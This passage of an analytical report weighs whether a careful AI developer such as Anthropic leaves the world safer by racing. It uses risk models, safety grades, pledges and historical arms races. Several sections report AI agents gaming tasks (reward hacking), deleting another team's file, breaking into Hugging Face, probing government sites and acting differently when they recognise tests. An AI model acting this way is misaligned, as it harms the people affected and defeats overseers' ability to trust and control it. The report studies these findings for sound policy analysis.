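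Now suppose the developer's presence does bring the technology forward, and each month of preparation cuts the risk by 2%. Without the developer, the risk would be 19.6% after a one-month delay, 17.7% after six months and 16% after about 11 months. At that point, the developer's caution only just makes up for the lost preparation time. The table gives this break-even delay for several invented cases, all with c at 10%. The last column uses a higher value of g, taken from Gan's model.

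| Invented case | Risk if it takes part | Risk if it stays out and d = 0 | Break-even d at g = 2% | Break-even d at g = 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o = 20%, k = 0 | 16% | 20% | 11 months | 2.6 months |
| o = 20%, k = 0.1 | 17.2% | 20% | 7.5 months | 1.7 months |
| o = 12%, k = 0 | 11.2% | 12% | 3.4 months | 0.8 months |
| o = 12%, k = 0.1 | 11.9% | 12% | a third of a month | about two days |
| Nobody else would build it | 10% | 0% | none | none |

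When the rival's risk is 12%, the careful developer is still safer, but by so little that small side effects cancel the gain. With k at 0.1, taking part does harm if it brings the technology forward by more than ten days. A developer would have to know its effect on the industry extremely well to rely on such a small advantage.

In the last row the developer has no competitors, so it is certain to be first, and taking part creates a 10% risk that would not otherwise exist. This is like the night coach when no other driver is free.

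Even a developer that never made a mistake might lose the race, so its caution has limited value. With c at zero and the other values as in the first row, the break-even delay at g = 2% is about 25 months. If the developer brought powerful AI forward by more than that, it would leave the world worse off.

These cases follow the first-to-build version of the argument. In the influence version, k is negative because the developer's example makes its rivals safer. If k is −0.1 in the first case, the break-even delay rises from 11 months to about 15. The influence version could also justify taking part for a developer with no chance of coming first, since a 10% cut in its rivals' risk would offset about five months of earlier arrival.

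### What a month of preparation is worth

The break-even delay is very sensitive to g, which nobody has measured. Gan's figure of 8.3% a month rests on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside safety checks could cut the risk during the most dangerous stretch of AI development from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the system as a twelve-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that reduction. Strictly, the 8.3% applies to the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, but applying it to the overall probability of catastrophe makes little difference when that probability is 20% or less.

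The sign of g is uncertain too. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, that AI systems already in use pose a danger every month that people keep running them. If safety research achieves nothing, going slowly only prolongs the exposure. In that case g is negative, and a developer does some good by bringing the technology forward.

Amodei's call for pacing assumes that time is valuable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The dispute is partly about g. Reducing a 20% risk to 1% would take more than 12 years if g is 2% a month, and just under three years if g is 8.3% a month.

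Amodei's optimism about what extra time to prepare could achieve also makes his case for taking part harder to defend. The more a year of preparation is worth, the more harm a company does if its presence brings powerful AI forward by a year. He could reply that Anthropic hardly affects the arrival date, or that it will make up for the lost time by slowing down later. But he must value time as highly when he assesses the harm from his company's own progress as he does when he argues for pacing.

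The case for taking part also depends on which catastrophe someone fears most. Someone who mainly fears that a rival would use AI to seize power may think that months of technical research would do little to change the rival's intentions. That makes g small and the safety difference large, and both favour taking part. Someone who mainly fears that nobody knows how to control the technology will tend to think that time is valuable and that the companies' differences in caution matter less.

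### Averaging over uncertain rivals

A developer seldom knows who would take its place. It might think the replacement could be either a rival with a 20% risk or one with a 12% risk. It can then work out the risk for each possible rival if it takes part and if it doesn't, weight the results by how likely each rival is, and compare the two averages.

Take another invented case in which d is six months, k is zero and g is 2%. Against the 20% rival, the risk is 16% if the careful developer takes part and 17.72% if it doesn't, a gain of 1.72 percentage points. Against the 12% rival, the figures are 11.2% and 10.63%, a loss of 0.57 points. If p is the chance that the rival is the dangerous one, taking part pays when

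1.72p > 0.57(1 − p),

which is when p exceeds about 25%. A developer that thought p was 30% would therefore have reason to take part even though the rival is probably the safer one. If it planned only for the most likely rival, it would stay out and leave the world in slightly more danger on average.

The threshold depends heavily on race pressure. If k is 0.1, the gain against the dangerous rival falls to about half a point and the loss against the safer one rises to 1.3 points. Taking part is then better than staying out only if p exceeds about 71%.

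The developer should also allow for the possibility that nobody else would build the technology. If a rival's risk would be 20% and the delay six months, taking part gains 1.72 points when there is a rival and loses 10 when there isn't. The developer should therefore stay out if the chance that nobody else would build is more than about 15%. So defenders of the argument have to be fairly confident, though not certain, that powerful AI is coming regardless.

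Averaging o and d separately can mislead because the two may be correlated. Suppose the dangerous rival and the safer one are equally likely to be the one that would otherwise build it, and the average delay is six months. If both would take six months, taking part lowers the average risk by about 0.6 points. If the dangerous rival would build at once and the safer one a year later, the reduction is 1.1 points. If the order is reversed, the reduction is only 0.2 points, since the world would have a year to prepare for the worst case. A developer that points to a reckless competitor therefore has to say how far behind that competitor is.

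### What earlier arrival is worth

The comparison so far covers only catastrophe. Advanced AI might also cure diseases and extend lives. If so, building it sooner would do some good, because fewer people would die before the treatments arrived. How much good depends on whether only people alive today count or future generations do too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without the technology isn't safe either.

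In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

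Bostrom then allows for waiting while the technology becomes safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The expected years of life from launching after t years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The best waiting time is

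t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative.

If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if it falls by 50% a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very fast and very slow progress both favour launching sooner, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress removes too little to make waiting worthwhile. The best wait also depends on how people value the future. If they discount future years of life at 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

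Bostrom asks when to launch, not who should build, but his formula can be used to estimate how much the replacement delay matters. In the first invented case, the risk is 16% with the careful developer and starts at 20% without it. Judged by risk alone, taking part stops being the better choice when it brings the technology forward by 11 months. Judged by the life-years of people alive today, and assuming superintelligence arrives now if the developer takes part, staying out doesn't match taking part until the delay reaches about 35 months, and it never does noticeably better.

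Most of that difference, however, comes from the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites add up to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of a world population of about eight billion. In a population with an average of 40 years left to live, most people don't die in the next two or three. With the actual death rate, the break-even delay is about 13 months, only a little longer than the figure for risk alone.

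Counting future generations removes even that small difference. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should care far more about whether humanity survives than about how soon it flourishes. Galaxies last for billions of years, so on this view cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than 10 million years. A delay of a few months is negligible by comparison, and the break-even figure returns to 11 months.

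Delay still exposes future generations to the risk that something else destroys humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching. Bostrom summarises the result as saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. In the first invented case, the chance of a safe launch starts at 80% and rises by 0.4 percentage points in the first month, a proportional gain of 0.5%. At that rate, waiting would be worse for future generations only if other threats had more than about a 6% chance of ending humanity each year.

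The disagreement over future generations matters most to people who think the risk is low. Suppose c is 1% and o is 2%. The formula still gives a break-even delay of 11 months. But each month of waiting lowers the risk by at most 0.04 percentage points, while about 0.065% of the people now alive die each month. If only those people count, delay is never worthwhile, and they benefit if the developer brings the technology forward. When o is 20%, a month of waiting initially lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, so both moral views favour some delay.

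In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom's 2026 paper. He complains that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about, and that setting them aside works as a "deniability clause" for reckless advice. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and wouldn't name even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

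Readers made similar objections under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of healthy life misses this. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but was working out its implications because it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He added that people who want their children to live long lives may want the same for their parents, which favours going faster.

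Haggstrom and Habryka are right that the model can't settle what society should do, and the paper disclaims any policy recommendation. But the risk comparison still matters despite the benefits. If the risk is near 20%, counting the benefits at the actual death rate lengthens the acceptable delay by only a couple of months. A developer that cites cures for disease as a reason to hurry either thinks the risk is small or gives little weight to safety research and future people.

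### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every month of preparation as equally useful. Bostrom expects the most valuable months to come once developers have a system capable of being dangerous but have not yet released it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He thinks it relatively attractive for the front-runner to use its lead to pause alone, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that present leads are only a few months long. If he is right, a careful developer could bring the technology forward by several months, pause for fewer months at the end, and still leave the world safer.

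The quantities also depend on each other, because a developer that raises q by moving faster is likely to raise c as well. Suppose the developer in the first invented case cuts tests, which improves its chance of being first from 0.4 to 0.6 but raises its own risk from 10% to 14%. The total risk rises from 16% to 16.4%, even before counting any effect on its rivals.

The formula's larger omission is the danger that remains after somebody builds the technology first. In Gan's second paper, by contrast, a catastrophe can start at any of the competing laboratories and harms them all. If the careful developer succeeds and a careless rival builds its own system a month later, the world still faces the rival's risk. If the careful developer's risk is 10%, the rival's is 20%, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, compared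 with 20% from the rival alone.

The failures may not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and face the same unsolved problems. If the careful developer would fail only in circumstances where its rival would fail too, the combined risk is 20%. That is lower than 28%, but the same as if the careful developer had stayed out. Being first therefore helps only if it lets the careful developer use its success to bring the risk below 20%, for example by making the rival's system safer, defending the world against it, or persuading governments to stop it.

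Finally, a developer can avoid losing control of AI and still do great harm with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover as one challenge, and mechanisms that concentrate power or lock in particular values as others. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if the powerful made AI obedient to themselves, they could rule everyone else permanently, which might be worse than extinction.

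How much the risk of a power grab weakens the case for taking part depends on whether the careful developer is also more trustworthy with power than its rival. Suppose that, if the careful developer builds AI without a catastrophe, there is a 10% chance that a small group uses it to take lasting control. If there is no such risk with the rival, the chance of a terrible outcome is 19.6% when the careful developer takes part and 20% when it doesn't, so nearly all the advantage of taking part is gone. If the rival poses the same 10% risk, the chances are 24.4% and 28%, and most of the advantage remains.

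## Who would build it instead

So far this report has used a single figure, o, for the risk if another developer builds powerful AI first. Its value depends on which developer that would be. The most alarming competitor, which defenders of the careful developer often cite, matters only to the extent that it would be more likely to build it first if the careful developer left.

In a hypothetical race, the careful developer has a 40% chance of coming first and runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. A close rival has a 36% chance of coming first and runs a 12% risk. A less cautious American company and a Chinese developer each have a 12% chance, with risks of 25% and 20%. The benefit of the careful developer taking part depends on how its 40% would be divided among the other three if it left. In the table, its presence doesn't make its rivals less careful. The last column gives the break-even delay,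 again assuming that each month of preparation cuts the risk by 2%.

| Who takes over the careful developer's 40% | Average risk of its replacements | Fall in overall risk if it takes part | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The close rival takes all of it | 12% | 0.8 points | 2.8 months |
| The close rival takes 80%, the others 10% each | 14.1% | 1.6 points | 5.6 months |
| All three, in proportion to their existing chances | 16.2% | 2.5 points | 8.2 months |
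| All three equally | 19% | 3.6 points | 11.5 months |
| The Chinese developer takes all of it | 20% | 4 points | 12.7 months |
| The less cautious American company takes all of it | 25% | 6 points | 18 months |

People who defend Anthropic by pointing to the most reckless company in the industry are relying on the last row, and people who think Anthropic and OpenAI are much the same are relying on the first. Averaging the three rivals equally also overstates the benefit here, because the safest of them is the most likely to win.

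The 80% row may be the most realistic, because if Anthropic gave up frontier work, many of its researchers, customers and investors would probably move to the company most like it. Who would replace Anthropic also depends on the date. When its founders left OpenAI, the obvious alternatives were OpenAI and Google. Since then Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies have built large models too, so there are more possible replacements and they differ more in how careful they are.

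### Grades and cheating rates

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is the broadest comparison of how careful the companies are. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, covering topics such as risk assessment, governance and openness. Anthropic came first with a C+ and led in five of the six subject areas. But in "existential safety", the area closest to the catastrophes at issue here, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, and panel members called the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

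In December, the testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers how models behave. One of its tests measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats on a task, for example by fooling the scoring system. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

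| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety grade | Share of runs in which a recent model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | – |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | – |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | – |
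| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | – |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | – |

Anthropic looks far more careful than xAI on both measures. Compared with OpenAI, it has a slightly better overall grade, the same grade for existential safety, and a model that cheats about five times as often. Someone at OpenAI could use the cheating rates to argue that OpenAI is the careful developer and Anthropic is the rival it has to stay ahead of.

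Today's cheating rates are a weak guide to c and o, the quantities that matter for the argument, because these are the chances that some future, much more capable system will cause a catastrophe. Cheating on everyday tasks may still be a sign of worse to come, a view that Cawley (2026) quotes in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

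However, cheating rates vary more within one company than between some companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences probably reflect how Google trained each model more than how much its leaders worry about catastrophe.

The ranking of the two leading companies also depends on the test. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five older models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives the rates as 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, and 9.1% and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models cheated less often in these tests, but OpenAI's did better in Gray Swan's tests less than five months later.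 AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. A low rate of cheating might mean that a model is honest, or only that it recognised the test. The same rate can also become more dangerous over time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

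### Pledges and pauses

Companies' published safety policies look more relevant, because they cover systems that don't exist yet. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy. It committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

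The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up its AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. In the second version, from 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

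Anthropic dropped the implied promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic weakened its commitment because of what it expected its rivals to do, and acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

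Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments also depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their standard, and delay if necessary. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in the more likely case, where the race is close and at least one rival is careless or hard to assess. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

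Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but later came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves in place a promise it won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

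The effect on the safety difference is less clear, because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. If all four companies became more dangerous in the same proportion, the ratio of c to o would not change, and neither would the arithmetic in favour of the most careful one, even though everyone would be in more danger.

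Six weeks after the institute's report, OpenAI announced that it had paused training anyway. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then adopted a rule that monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September OpenAI paused training again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

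A week later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company hopes this documentation will eventually amount to "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but for now it calls them an aspiration.

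It is hard to tell from the pauses how careful OpenAI is. A company that stops training after an accident is more careful than one that carries on, but it may be less careful than one that avoided the accident. Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but a company with weaker monitoring would also find fewer reasons to pause. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

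Amodei argues that people should judge Anthropic by what it has given up. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to conflict with its mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, the new scaling policy, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, strict filters against biological weapons, and support for California's AI safety law. He called some of the items on Calvin's list mistakes but said that the safety measures far outweighed them.

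Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than promises, because a company that cares little about safety has less reason to take them. But they are evidence only of how Anthropic acts while it is rich and near the front of the field. The argument depends on what it would do in the last months before powerful AI, with a rival close behind, when delay might lose it first place. None of these companies has been in that situation.

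### A Chinese developer

Amodei's main reason for rejecting a halt is that an authoritarian state might build AI first. Some evidence about how careful developers are supports the view that a Chinese lead would be worse. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored above D-, and InternetUA reports that open models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher on the index than xAI, an American company, so the least careful developer is not obviously Chinese.

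The stronger argument against a Chinese lead is that a government that already suppresses opposition could use advanced AI to make its rule permanent, even if its engineers controlled the technology perfectly. Suppose that in the invented race, if the careful developer stayed out, the close rival would inherit 80% of its chances and the other two developers, one of them Chinese, would inherit 10% each. A Chinese developer that avoids catastrophe has a 30% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and any other developer has a 5% chance. The careful developer's participation then lowers the chance of catastrophe or permanent dictatorship by about 2.4 percentage points. Half of that reduction comes from keeping the Chinese developer out of first place, although it would be the replacement only one time in ten. If the chance of dictatorship were 5% for everyone, the total reduction would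 be about 1.6 points.

The possibility of a Chinese victory can matter to the case for Anthropic even if it is unlikely, but a defender of the company has to explain why its departure would make that victory more likely. If Anthropic left, a Chinese developer would still have to overtake OpenAI, Google and every other American company. The possibility of a Chinese victory is therefore a better reason for the United States to stay in the race than for any particular company to do so.

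Rendall and colleagues argue that even the United States should not race. It could lose, and racing could lead to war, for example if each side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Racing would also encourage both countries to neglect safety, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten both. They add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American efforts to win could prompt China to start racing.

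William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he admits that he fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he is more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners. Saunders and Amodei disagree partly about whether a seizure of power or a loss of control is the more likely catastrophe.

A possible state project makes the comparison harder. Rendall and colleagues expect states in general to demand AI that serves their own interests. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches human abilities. The original Manhattan Project is the best-known case of building a dangerous technology to stop somebody worse from having it first.

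### Misjudging rivals in earlier races

The American atomic bomb project began with a reasonable fear that Germany might build the bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and it had just gained control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn him that such bombs might be possible.

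But by early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it handed most of the research over to civilians. The Americans didn't know this, and they opened their bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943, after Germany had in effect stopped competing.

The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of a leading German physicist in newly captured Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Its physicists hadn't achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done two years earlier. The mission kept searching until the spring of 1945 and found nothing to change that conclusion.

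Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The project had begun in order to deter Hitler, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had never been close to building its own.

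What happened in 1944 is more troubling for the careful developer than the original mistake. A company might start building AI because it reasonably fears a particular rival, then find other reasons to continue when the rival turns out to be slower or more careful than expected. Saunders therefore recommends that anyone in a race write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. One of his conditions is that the adversary has changed enough that its victory would no longer be so much worse. He also warns against racing one's "own shadow", which means assuming that a race is close without checking.

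American politicians made a similar mistake after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, when they feared a "missile gap". In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Soviets probably had about four.

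The 1958 estimate was of what Soviet industry could produce if it tried. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were large and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for better ones. Khrushchev also boasted about missiles he didn't have. The Americans deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, long after they knew that the gap had been in their favour. Saunders sees a danger of the same error with China, and argues that nobody should justify a race by calculating how fast China could build data centres. He says people need to track what it is actually building.

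Rivals can also be closer than they seem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take up to 20 years to build an atomic bomb. They tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the CIA still thought that the Soviets could not have one before mid-1950 and that mid-1953 was the most likely date.

Groves had underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could find. They also had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who gave them details of the American design. Their first bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The American project had begun as a race against Germany and ended up helping the Soviet Union catch up. A careful developer could also overestimate its head start if a rival can steal its model or use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

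These errors were all about whether a rival was building a weapon, how many it had or how soon it would succeed. A careful AI developer has to judge those things and also how safely the rival would build, which is harder. Satellites could eventually photograph missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that people are bad at measuring what it can do. No evidence available today could settle how OpenAI's managers will behave under pressure two years from now.

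### A reason to keep distrusting

When the evidence is this thin, a developer's judgment of its rivals can easily be biased. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November.

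Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh argues that this becomes harder to justify the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, so the company has an incentive to stay pessimistic about them, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Individual employees have the same incentive, because people who joined Anthropic to do good would find it painful to conclude that they had made the world worse. Zarkesh reports not fully recognising this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

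In Zarkesh's account, the belief has shaped the company's decisions. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. At each stage, staff who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals had an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which made compromises on safety easier to defend. Zarkesh also blames Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China for hindering cooperation to slow AI down.

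In November OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep secret, showing how quickly its basic models are improving. Zarkesh calls this an "olive branch", but concedes that OpenAI may have published the figures because it would do well under limits based on them. Anthropic could reasonably believe either explanation, but only the second supports its case for staying ahead.

The distrust may be accurate even if the company has a motive for it. Saunders had no stake in Anthropic's success and still lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, partly because OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that threatened their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI changed those agreements only after they became public. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the safety index in the first half of 2026. All four leading American companies have weakened their promises to pause, so a cautious person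 would not take any of their assurances on trust.

Zarkesh's argument is about bias, so it can't show whether Anthropic is right about OpenAI. It does give outsiders reason to discount what Anthropic says about its rivals, as they would any company's opinion of its competitors. OpenAI has an equal incentive to find fault with Anthropic, and someone who resigned from Anthropic may also be more comfortable believing that leaving was right. Zarkesh doesn't think Anthropic should close. In the letter, Zarkesh praises the company for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety, and argues that it no longer needs a low opinion of others to justify its existence.

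The incentive is most harmful where how careful Anthropic has to be depends on its own view of its rivals. Its commitment to match its competitors' safety standards applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough. If it wrongly distrusts even one competitor, it frees itself from the commitment and strengthens its reason for staying ahead. It could reduce this problem by saying in advance what each rival would have to do to earn its trust, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether the rival had done it.

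## How soon someone else would build it

The case for taking part weakens as the replacement delay grows, and in the first invented case above it fails once the delay passes 11 months. The length of the delay depends on whether the alternative is that the company was never founded or that it stops today. If Amodei and his colleagues had not started Anthropic in 2021, they would probably have gone on building language models at OpenAI or elsewhere, and investors would have put some of Anthropic's money into other laboratories. But those laboratories would have had one fewer competitor and could not have studied Anthropic's papers and products. Stopping today would not undo the effects of that competition or remove the published ideas, and rivals would compete for Anthropic's staff, chips and customers.

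Suppose the careful developer would finish in T months and has a lead of L months over its nearest rival. If it stops, the rival's speed changes by a proportion s. The rival then needs (T + L)/(1 + s) months, so the replacement delay is

d = (T + L)/(1 + s) − T.

The rival might speed up because it has hired the developer's engineers, or slow down because it can no longer copy the developer's work. The table shows the delay for a three-month lead. A negative delay means powerful AI arrives sooner because the developer stopped.

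| Change in the rival's speed | Delay if the developer was 12 months from finishing | Delay if it was 36 months from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 4.7 months | 7.3 months |
| No change | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10% faster | 1.6 months | −0.5 months |
| 25% faster | none | −4.8 months |

How much rivals gain depends on how the company stops. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that ends frontier training but moves its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and starts again if nobody else pauses. Rivals would then gain few of its people, at least at first. Some engineers would surely leave for a company still building at the frontier, and customers would gradually leave as the products aged.

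A careful developer's departure delays powerful AI less if the developer might not have come first anyway. If it has a 40% chance of coming first, and would do so by three months, its departure directly causes an average delay of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months. A much longer delay would have to come from indirect effects, such as rivals missing ideas that they would not have had without it.

### Gaps between models

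The most obvious evidence about replacement delay is the lag between one company's model and its rivals'. This lag is hard to measure among the leading American companies because they use models internally before releasing them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from the testing organisation METR to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. A rival that was behind Anthropic could therefore look level with it by releasing its models sooner.

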